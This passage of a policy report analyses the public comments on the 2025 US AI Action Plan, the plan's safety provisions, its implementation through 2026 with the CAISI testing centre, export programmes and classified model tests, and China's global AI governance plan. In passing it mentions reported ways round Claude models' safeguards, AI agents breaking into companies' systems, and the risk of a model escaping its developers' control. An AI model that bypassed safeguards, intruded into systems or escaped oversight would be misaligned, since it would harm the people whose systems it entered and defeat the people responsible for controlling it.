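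The notice listed 20 topics but asked no specific questions about them, as the Open Legal Blog Archive's *February 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025) pointed out. Chips, data centres and energy came first. Risks came about halfway down, shortly before "technical and safety standards", the only topic with the word "safety" in it. In 2016 OSTP had put safety and control third out of eleven topics. Listing such topics took as little effort as writing a safety chapter in a plan. Readers could learn more from the stated aim of dominance, which was a change from Biden's order, whose title had referred to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.

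Respondents had just over five weeks, until 15 March, to send up to 15 pages, although the White House later described the period as seven weeks. They had to state their names and agree that the government could reuse their text "without attribution". Officials could therefore copy a proposal into the plan without naming its source, which makes influence hard to trace.

### Who answered

Most commenters seem to have responded at the last minute. The Open Legal Blog Archive counted a little over 325 comments on 13 March, and the law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 eight days later. The government had still not released any of them. Outsiders could read only the submissions that companies and industry groups chose to post themselves, according to *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Commentary on the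 submissions that March therefore mostly covered organisations with policy departments.

On 24 April OSTP published 10,068 responses. NITRD, which collected them, had removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions, and it warned that the responses did not represent the government's views.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, used AI to extract recommendations from every response and put them in a searchable database. Canada's government later used AI to sort the replies to its own consultation. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313 of the responses, or about 93%. Around 95% of these concerned AI and copyright, and many discussed the effects on artists. More than 90% were very short, negative in tone and without substance. About 40% were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, even though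 the notice required names.

IFP then concentrated on 721 submissions from organisations, which contained most of the usable policy ideas. It used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations and tag each with one or more of 20 topics. Of these, 1,129 were about infrastructure, 721 about security and 194 about export controls. About one in eight (605) were about gathering evidence of AI's risks, including proposals for standard tests for frontier models, a system for reporting incidents and full funding for the government's testing institute. The companies that build frontier models tended to avoid this topic and wrote more about infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad.

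*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), combined a similar automated method with a close reading of 45 submissions. The team had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classify each respondent as "Big Tech", "Small Tech" or "Civil Society" and give each response up to two of six worldviews, ranging from "accelerationist", for those who want speed and few rules, to "safety advocate", for those most worried about catastrophic risks. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of respondent about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85%. The team used Gemini, the cheaper model, for the full set, corrected some errors by hand and discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 responses from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

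The last figure needs some care because the team's civil society group includes individuals, governments, trade associations and companies outside the technology sector, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. Totals for the group therefore mostly describe individuals. The worldview labels have a similar problem. The researchers told the model to apply the label "national security hawk" to any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition. But officials had asked how to keep America dominant, so many respondents would have used that language whatever policies they wanted.

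Carvão and colleagues also called the responses a "representative snapshot" of American opinion, but IFP's figures contradict this, because individuals wrote in large numbers about only one subject. The close readings are more useful because they show what particular organisations wanted and how they argued for it.

### Safety, copyright, chips and state laws

Companies disagreed about safety. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the testing body that the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department. It also argued that the law should require developers to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks. As evidence of such risks, it reported that its latest model showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development.

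Carvão and colleagues found that the industry rarely argued for safety measures, with Anthropic a notable exception. Just Security, a law and policy journal, compared about a dozen submissions and reported that OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute. Google opposed mandatory disclosures that could help attackers bypass a model's safeguards. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to regulation based on "speculative fear".

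Civil rights groups often used "safety" in a different sense. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was concerned about wrongful arrests, refused loans and lost jobs, and wanted legally enforceable audits for bias. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took a position closer to Anthropic's. It wanted the government to run realistic simulations of AI-driven attacks and require developers to respond to them. Counting the submissions that mention "safety" would group these requests together, even though a government could grant some and refuse the rest.

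AI companies and the people whose work they use disagreed about copyright. OpenAI wanted to keep training models on copyrighted material under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In a passage quoted by the consultancy ML Strategies, it argued that if Chinese companies had free access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, wanted AI companies to license publishers' work and disclose how they used it.

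The companies also disagreed about export controls. Anthropic wanted to stop sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and to limit exports of some model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Meta, which released its models' weights, said controls on open weights would help China. Google wanted new rules to burden American cloud companies less. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the existing "reactive" controls hurt American companies without slowing China much. But IFP found that most recommendations on the subject were for stronger or more effective controls.

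Industry agreed more about state laws. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted federal law to override state rules on AI. Venture capital firms agreed, because start-ups can't afford to comply with 50 sets of rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that state legislatures were already dealing with the fairness questions that concerned it.

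### From submission to plan

After the White House published its plan on 23 July, Anthropic announced that many of the recommendations "reflect" its submission. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) reprinted the claim. Both had an interest in it, since it suggested that the company had influence and that the White House had listened. The reprint used an ellipsis in place of the passage in Anthropic's *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* where the company asked for transparency rules and criticised the government's decision to allow H20 sales to China again. A foreign official who read only the White House version would have thought Anthropic was more satisfied with the plan than it was.

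One of the matches Anthropic listed was a new request for information about federal regulations that hold back AI. In March, the company had made a related but narrower request, that agencies identify and remove barriers to their own use of AI. The January order had already directed officials to look for obstacles, and the White House linked the plan's wider review of regulations to another deregulation order from that month. The government would almost certainly have done something similar without Anthropic's submission.

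The submissions more plausibly influenced the survival of the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and the Center for Data Innovation had both asked the government to keep it, and OpenAI had suggested a new role for it. The Biden administration had created the institute, and the January order gave officials an easy way to close it. Instead, the new administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The action plan, as copied in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), gave CAISI work on evaluating models and on making them easier to understand and control. The submissions may have helped, but companies have other ways to reach officials, and the plan does not credit any submissions for its policies.

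A third proposal may have come partly from abroad. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025) listed speeding up the use of AI across the economy as its first priority. Just Security quotes a passage in which the centre recommended Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan as a model for this. Four months later, the White House wrote in its own plan that slow adoption was the main bottleneck. This is a plausible route for policy diffusion, from Britain to American officials through an American think tank. However, the centre wanted agencies to write adoption strategies for each sector, while the White House proposed places where companies could test AI tools under relaxed rules. The White House did not cite Britain in that passage, and officials could easily have noticed slow adoption for themselves.

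Such matches are weak evidence because IFP's database contains 4,784 recommendations, so a reader could find a precedent in it for almost any sensible proposal in the plan. Cases where the comments differed from the administration's known preferences are more useful.

Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP compared the American AI Action Plan with 755 comments from organisations, the number left when IFP's count of 9,313 individuals is subtracted from the total. The plan matched many organisations' wishes on AI education, energy for data centres and cooperation between government and business. It also gave great prominence to removing "woke" bias from AI, which only a few organisations had treated as a priority. It left out copyright, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, all of which had wide support.

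The omission of copyright shows how little the number of comments counted. By IFP's figures, some 8,800 individuals wrote about copyright, but the White House left it out of the plan. The omission did not mean that the government was neutral, because President Trump said in his speech launching the plan that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation. The plan did not propose a privacy law because only Congress could pass one and the White House kept legislative proposals out of the plan.

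Industry had asked the White House to override state AI laws. The White House instead told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan noted that this was about as far as it could go without Congress, which had just left a moratorium on such laws out of its budget bill. The administration and industry wanted much the same thing, so the comments could have added support, but they are not needed to explain the result.

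### What a comment file shows readers abroad

The comments can help foreign governments judge which parts of the plan are likely to last, even if they changed little in it. The White House supported open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Meta, IBM and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, had all argued for them, and Stanford HAI (2025) had put open innovation first among its four priorities. A later administration that tried to restrict open models would face opposition from all these organisations. The campaign against "woke" AI had far fewer supporters among the organisations that commented, so it probably depends more on who is president.

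The comments also reveal disputes that the plan leaves out. They show considerable American concern about copyright, which a European official might have missed because the plan does not mention it. Organisations that otherwise disagreed often supported the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Foreign regulators could therefore expect many American companies to keep using it, whatever the White House thought of particular passages.

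Some submissions contain information that other governments would have trouble getting elsewhere. Anthropic told OSTP that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as early as late 2026 or 2027, and that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027. It also warned that a Biden-era rule let some countries buy up to 1,700 advanced chips per order without review, and that smugglers might take advantage of this. Those countries could learn from the same passage which of their privileges an American company wanted to reduce. Anthropic had products to sell and policies to promote, so foreign readers had reason to check its forecasts against other sources.

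It is harder to establish whether foreigners took part. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) addressed "the American people", but the formal notice accepted comments from "any other interested parties" and did not exclude anyone by nationality. None of the three analyses sorts respondents by country or identifies a foreign government among them. Because so many responses were anonymous, some may have come from foreign individuals, and international trade associations could have represented foreign companies. There is no good evidence that other governments used this consultation to lobby the US government.

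In a Federal Register (2025) notice that April, officials asked for ideas for a new AI research plan and said they would also draw on the earlier comments. A proposal missing from the July plan may therefore still appear in a later one.

### The requests that followed

The White House plan led to two more requests for information that autumn, one about regulations that hinder AI and one about exports. Safety had a different role in each.

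| Request | Comment period | What officials asked | Treatment of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI action plan | 6 February to 15 March 2025 | Priority actions, with 20 suggested topics | Risks and safety standards among the topics |
| Regulations that hinder AI | 26 September to 27 October 2025 | Six questions about federal rules and how to change them | No question about AI's dangers, but one about preserving the aims of existing rules |
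| AI exports | Late October to 28 November 2025 | 28 questions about a programme to sell American AI abroad | No question about safety; several about national security |

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was much more specific than the February request. OSTP asked respondents to name the rules that hindered them and cite the relevant passages of federal law. It described five kinds of barrier, such as rules written on the assumption that a human makes every decision and rules too vague for companies to know how to comply. Existing procedures for approving medical devices, for example, do not easily fit diagnostic software that keeps changing.

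OSTP also wrote that the country could not realise AI's benefits through "complete de-regulation". It wanted policies that protected the public interest, mainly because public trust would lead to faster adoption. This is a clearer defence of regulation than anything in the February notice, and it suggests that officials wanted to adapt many rules rather than abolish them. They asked about waivers, pilot programmes and clearer guidance, but not about which dangers had no rules covering them, so a respondent worried about frontier AI had to raise the subject unprompted.

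Requests like these commit a government to very little, and OSTP said it would not reply to individual submissions. Changing a regulation takes a more demanding procedure. At a Senate hearing on 10 September, Senator Tammy Baldwin asked OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, how the government would protect water supplies if it relaxed clean water rules for data centres. Kratsios replied that any change would go through "notice and comment", in which an agency publishes a proposed rule before making it final. Foreign readers could then compare the proposed rule with the final one.

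According to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), Kratsios also told senators that the Commerce Department had 90 days from the July order to invite companies to propose packages of American AI for export. More than 90 days after the order, the department published a request for information about how to write that invitation. The delay suggests that officials had not settled the programme's terms, so their questions were probably genuine.

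Foreigners had a clearer place in this consultation. The department expected mainly companies to respond, but its notice in the Federal Register also mentioned "potential buyers of American AI exports". The department asked when foreign companies should be allowed to join the groups selling the packages, what role foreign governments should play, whether the United States should create a "trusted partner" status for some of them, and which countries should have priority. Other governments could see that Washington was considering ranking its customers but had not yet decided how.

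The notice dealt at length with security. Each package had to include measures to protect AI models from attack, and sellers had to comply with export controls. The department also asked whether it should promote "high-quality technical standards" abroad, which could include safety standards. It did not ask whether exported models should be tested for dangerous capabilities, or what buyers should be told about the results.

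The request drew 238 comments. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* reported that many foreign governments were asking whether the packages would include their own companies' chips, models or applications. It said American officials had made the offer sound like a choice between buying from the United States and buying from China, and that this pushed countries towards sovereign AI. It advised the department to welcome allies as partners, provided they did not shut American companies out of their markets.

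## America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

President Trump launched the plan on 23 July 2025 at a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has 23 pages of text and three signatories: Michael Kratsios, who ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the president on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who signed as national security adviser. In most countries, economics, science or communications ministries lead on AI strategy, so Rubio's signature as national security adviser was an early hint of how the plan would treat risk.

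### Three pillars

The White House started from the premise that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It divided the work of building that ecosystem into three pillars.

The first pillar, on innovation, begins with removing rules. The plan told agencies to find and revise or repeal anything that unnecessarily hindered AI, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years. To support this, the White House quoted Vice President Vance's speech in Paris that February against "onerous regulation". The pillar also covers skills, science, the use of AI in government and support for open models. The plan described the decision to release a model openly as "fundamentally up to the developer", even though nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

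The second pillar supports data centres, the electricity grid and chip factories, mostly through faster permits and the use of federal land. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers selling American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from adversaries, opposing Chinese influence in international bodies, testing frontier models and preventing the misuse of biology.

### What the plan promised on safety

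America's AI Action Plan says on page 22 that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It put CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, in charge of evaluating frontier models for these dangers "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but did not propose requiring companies to take part. The plan justified testing partly as a source of intelligence, on the grounds that American models were ahead and the dangers found in them would show what adversaries would soon have. CAISI was also to examine foreign models for backdoors and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

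America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that AI systems are poorly understood, and says that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on three problems that safety researchers also work on: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model within limits) and robustness against deliberate attempts to fool it. The stated reason is that the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems where lives are at stake.

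The plan went furthest on safety in biosecurity, where it came closest to a binding rule. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from companies, and a person who wanted to build a dangerous virus with an AI model's help might have to buy from one of them. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This requirement would apply to research institutions, not AI developers. The plan also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

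The White House also ordered NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, which many of the organisations commenting on the plan had supported. Because the framework is voluntary, the deletions ended no legal duty, but they narrowed the American government's official account of what counts as an AI risk. This matters abroad wherever companies and regulators use the framework.

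The harshest language was about international bodies. The White House complained that too many efforts by the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and others promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or reflected the influence of Chinese companies. The OECD and the G7 consist mostly or entirely of American allies. The White House directed officials to argue in these forums for approaches that favoured innovation and "American values". For export controls, it preferred agreements among smaller groups of countries. If allies sold adversaries what America would not, it was prepared to use tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States controls some foreign goods made with American technology.

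### Abandoned, or recast as security

America's AI Action Plan can be read as a sign that the United States had given up on AI safety. It does not require developers to test their models, report accidents or publish anything about risk. It treats regulation mainly as an obstacle and praises the president for rescinding Biden's "dangerous actions" on AI.

The other reading is that the administration kept much of the work but changed the reason for it. The Commerce Department had done the same with its testing centre seven weeks earlier, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name. The plan then gave CAISI a part in more than a dozen recommended actions, from testing frontier models to setting standards for secure data centres, which suggests that the administration did not want to abandon the subject.

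The text supports the second reading better, with an important qualification. The plan covers dangers that resemble an attack, such as bioweapons, hacking and sabotaged foreign software, but mostly drops harms without an enemy, such as a biased loan decision. The risk that a model escapes its developers' control falls between the two. The research programme would help with it, but the White House discussed control as a matter of reliability for military users.

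A government that had abandoned safety would do nothing when a dangerous model appeared, while one that had recast safety as security would act, probably in secret and through its security agencies, and would probably worry more about foreigners than about its own citizens. By the summer of 2026 there was evidence to choose between these two readings.

### What backed the words

President Trump signed three executive orders with the plan, each making part of it binding on federal agencies. The orders required agencies to buy AI models free of what he considered ideological bias, speed up permits for data centres, and set up a programme for selling American AI abroad. None dealt with frontier testing, interpretability or biosecurity, so the plan's passages on those subjects remained recommendations.

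Funding followed a similar pattern. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion for power line upgrades, and the National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories. These sums are not directly comparable, because testing costs far less than power lines. But $10 million is very little for a centre with so many tasks in a country with most of the world's leading AI companies. Quek's experiments suggest that a foreign ministry could reasonably have given CAISI's budget about as much weight as a paragraph of text.

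Export policy did not match the plan's words either. The White House wrote that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security in the same month that it let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. The plan called for new controls on components of chipmaking equipment and for officials to explore ways of verifying where chips are. A year later, the administration had yet to make major revisions to the Biden-era controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole in the export of AI chips, but the plan probably did not prompt it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving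 Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

### How readers abroad understood it

Within a week, the British think tank Chatham House published *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). It argued that other countries had published AI plans, but that the American one might be the first that really mattered, because the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's own projects would together supply perhaps 2% of global computing power. In Chatham House's view, the White House saw the rest of the world as a market that either America or China would supply, and offered allies little in return for their dependence.

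In the plan, the White House offered the full range of American AI technology, from chips to technical standards, to any country that would join "America's AI alliance", but said little about what members would decide together. In the White House (2025) launch announcement, Rubio said the plan would ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology". The White House also wanted allies to enforce its export controls. Chatham House recognised that this allowed for cooperation on security, but noted that the plan did not call for global collaboration on AI safety.

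Chatham House told middle powers to treat the plan as a "wake-up call" and prepare to choose between building sovereign AI and accepting American technology "with all its strings attached". It saw an opportunity in the plan's support for open models, because a country like Britain could build its own products on them without upsetting Washington. Meta had been releasing its models' weights for years, so Chatham House overstated the change when it wrote that American companies had until then kept their models proprietary. Its advice does not depend on that claim, because a country can adapt a downloaded model and run it on its own machines regardless of who released it first.

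The Chinese specialist Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, concentrated on the plan's domestic side. She inferred that the United States was moving towards "permissionless innovation", in which progress comes before precaution. Xiao (2025), in *Behind America's New AI Policy*, attributed the change to the influence of the "tech right", the conservative entrepreneurs and investors of Silicon Valley, several of whom had taken government posts. Sacks was her main example. She also pointed out that both the Biden and Trump administrations regarded AI as essential to national security and wanted America to stay ahead, though in her account they differed over how to do so.

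Xiao made no recommendations to Beijing or anyone else. She overstated one passage, writing that the plan tied federal money directly to how lightly a state regulated AI. The White House told agencies to "consider" a state's rules and to limit funding only where those rules might make it less effective, and it said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Her general conclusion about deregulation was well founded, but she did not mention the plan's passages on frontier testing, interpretability or biosecurity. A reader who relied on her article would have been surprised by what the administration did the following June.

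Neither Xiao nor Chatham House spoke for a government. The Chinese government published a global AI plan three days after the American one. The best evidence of how allied governments responded is what they later signed and did. Thirty-five countries signed an American statement on AI in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed a Chinese model with CAISI, the renamed American centre, so Britain, at least, still considered the centre worth working with.

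### The audit of August 2026

The Wilson Center checked the plan's recommendations against the public record up to 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The Wilson Center correctly concluded that a majority of the recommendations had made progress, but it defined completion generously. It counted a recommendation as complete when the administration had produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a procurement scheme. The auditors acknowledged that the record was strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. They found less evidence that anyone had built infrastructure, trained workers or completed transactions. For example, the government had selected infrastructure sites and opened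 funding competitions, but the auditors could not attribute any completed data centres or additional megawatts to the plan.

The 33 unverifiable recommendations are not necessarily failures. Some concern intelligence agencies and the armed forces, which may have acted without saying so. But foreign readers cannot see such actions, so they have little more reason to believe the plan's promises than if nothing had been done.

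The audit's findings on the safety commitments are mixed. CAISI had published evaluations of two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary joint assessment with Britain of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The auditors saw this as evidence of a working evaluation service, but they could not tell whether other agencies used its findings. All three models are Chinese, which fits a plan that treated safety as part of a contest with China.

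The administration had made very little visible progress on biosecurity. The auditors found no replacement for the 2024 rules on DNA screening, under which suppliers still attest to their own compliance, and no system for sharing information about suspicious customers. The White House had used its firmest safety language on biosecurity, so firm wording was a poor guide to its actions.

### Selling American AI

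The administration delivered more on exports, although slowly. In March 2026, about five months after Trump's 90-day deadline, the Department of Commerce (2026) invited companies to propose packages. By July it had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned at the same time that they were short of staff for the work. On 16 November the department named the first 33 groups of companies.

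Each group offers a complete set of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will present these packages to foreign governments from a "menu". When a customer chooses a package, its sellers get faster export reviews, help from American officials and priority for federal finance. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for single deals without offering the full set.

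The programme's menu closely matches Chatham House's picture of allies as customers. The order behind the programme was also meant to ensure that American "standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop. If that works, a country that buys an American package may also adopt American assumptions about testing and oversight without having consulted its own public on them.

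It is less clear whether the programme changes what anyone buys. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway. Salesforce's place among the 33 lends some weight to their worry, since the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. By late August, the Wilson Center had found no public financing commitment tied to a selected package, but no packages had been selected by then. A better test will be whether buyers sign contracts they would not have signed without the programme.

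The diplomatic side of the plan is Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. At its second summit, in June 2026, 35 countries signed an AI Opportunity Statement. According to the Wilson Center, the summit covered the security of AI infrastructure, supplies of critical minerals and chips, cooperation on data, and common standards. In August the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

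Thirty-five signatures show that many governments preferred to be part of an American arrangement, but they are weaker evidence that those governments shared Washington's view of safety. Signing a statement is easy, and a country that needs chips has a good reason to sign whatever it thinks of the rest of the plan. The Wilson Center's list of what the summit covered also doesn't include testing models for dangerous capabilities.

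### The security turn of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes as the administration's first direct step into evaluating frontier models before release. The order told security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The government then asks developers whose models cross a secret threshold to hand them over to it for up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, though developers may refuse. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out that the order expressly disclaims any power to license models or approve their release.

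According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump had been due to sign a more extensive draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Sacks, one of the plan's three signatories, had by then left his post. He was reported, in effect, to have weakened the administration's largest step towards the testing that the plan recommended. This fits Xiao's account of who had influence in Washington, although she had not expected such an order.

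In the same month, the administration acted much more forcefully by placing a temporary export control on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to the Wilson Center, it was responding to reports from Anthropic's partners of ways to get round the models' safeguards. The control limited access for people who were not "US persons", a legal category that mainly covers citizens and permanent residents. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the control on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Access began to return the next day.

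The limit was a binding rule that cut an American company off from foreign customers, which makes it strong evidence that the administration had not abandoned safety altogether. It also shows what the administration meant by safety, because the restriction fell on foreigners even though a weakness in a model's safeguards is just as useful to an American criminal. Part of the explanation may be legal, since the Commerce Department had export controls and no comparable power over releases at home. Either way, the government acted on the danger it had described in the plan, that foreigners who would misuse a powerful model might obtain one.

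The plan promised American AI to every willing country, but within a year Washington showed that it could withdraw a leading model from foreign users. According to the Wilson Center, the limit applied to anyone who was not a US person, including users in allied countries. For a middle power facing the choice that Chatham House described, those few weeks of restricted access were better evidence of the conditions attached to American AI than anything in the plan.

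### Testing out of public view

Treating AI safety as a security matter also makes it more secret. On 3 August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in September.

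Keeping hacking tests secret is justified because a published test could teach attackers what to try and companies how to pass. But under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that outsiders could not catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, check the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

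CAISI might have supplied the public half of the work, but its leadership was unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that politics would bias the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it influence and money.

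On 29 September, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a voluntary safety pact and renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The State Department extended the new term to its emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, so foreign officials can no longer assume that the term has this meaning in American documents.

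Under the pact, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not said how it will check on them. Foreign regulators were able to read CAISI's reports on Chinese models and use them in their own decisions, but they cannot do the same with classified benchmarks or an unpublished framework.

### State laws and the new Congress

The plan's picture of a country with almost no rules for frontier AI was never quite accurate. California and New York have passed laws regulating frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted, and companies that sell worldwide have to take account of them. The administration has worked to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, an executive order set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge, and the Justice Department formed a task force to challenge them the next month. The department later joined a lawsuit by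 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

Lawsuits can remove state rules only one at a time, so in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to set a single national standard. Its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence proposed overriding some state AI laws but leaving states their powers over child protection, zoning, procurement and public services. It also asked Congress to protect children, address the effects of data centres on local communities and prevent censorship. The Wilson Center's summary of these requests does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities. A bipartisan draft bill released in early June would create a federal framework and temporarily suspend certain state laws.

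In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The election does not repeal any of the plan, and Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, still directs the agencies that run the export programme, grant permits and test models. A new law needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

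Foreign governments can therefore expect some parts of the plan to last longer than others. The export packages and faster permits depend on the president's orders and will probably continue as long as he wants them. Overriding state laws depends on Congress, where Democrats can now demand federal safety duties in exchange or refuse. CAISI's budget also depends on Congress, which could raise it, establish the centre in law and require it to publish again. OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

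The Wilson Center suggested that Congress require regular public reports on all 103 recommendations. These reports would show foreign governments which of the 33 unverifiable recommendations the administration had carried out, unless that information was also classified.

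## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points concern how countries should develop and govern AI together. It sets no targets for Chinese industry, which the State Council addressed a month later in a domestic programme called "AI Plus". That programme is the closer match to the American plan, although many foreign readers compared the American plan with the Shanghai one.

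### A conference as publisher

The Foreign Ministry published an English text on its website on the day of the announcement, so Beijing clearly wanted foreigners to read it. The ministry named the conference as the publisher. This affects how far the text commits China, because ministries and provincial governments are expected to act on a State Council document, such as the 2017 AI development plan, but a conference cannot give them instructions. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* therefore treated the text as a sign of the direction of Chinese policy and expected the American plan to have more direct effects.

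The plan was still close to an official statement. Several national ministries founded the conference in 2018, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*, and the premier announced the plan himself. The Chinese government could take credit for the proposals without making any ministry responsible for them.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan calls on "all parties" to act, from governments and companies to individual citizens. Most of its sentences begin with "we need to", "we support" or "we encourage", without defining "we". It gives no Chinese agency a task, promises no money and sets no deadlines. In signalling theory, this is cheap talk. Nobody in China could hold a minister to the plan, though developing countries might complain if nothing followed.

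### What the plan contains

In its tenth point, on safety, the Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for "timely risk assessment", a system for testing AI, rules that vary with the type and level of risk, shared information about threats, and emergency plans. It also calls for more work on interpretability and for ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. It does not mention bioweapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. Governments worried about frontier AI and governments worried only about fraud and leaked data could both cite it in support of most of what they wanted to do.

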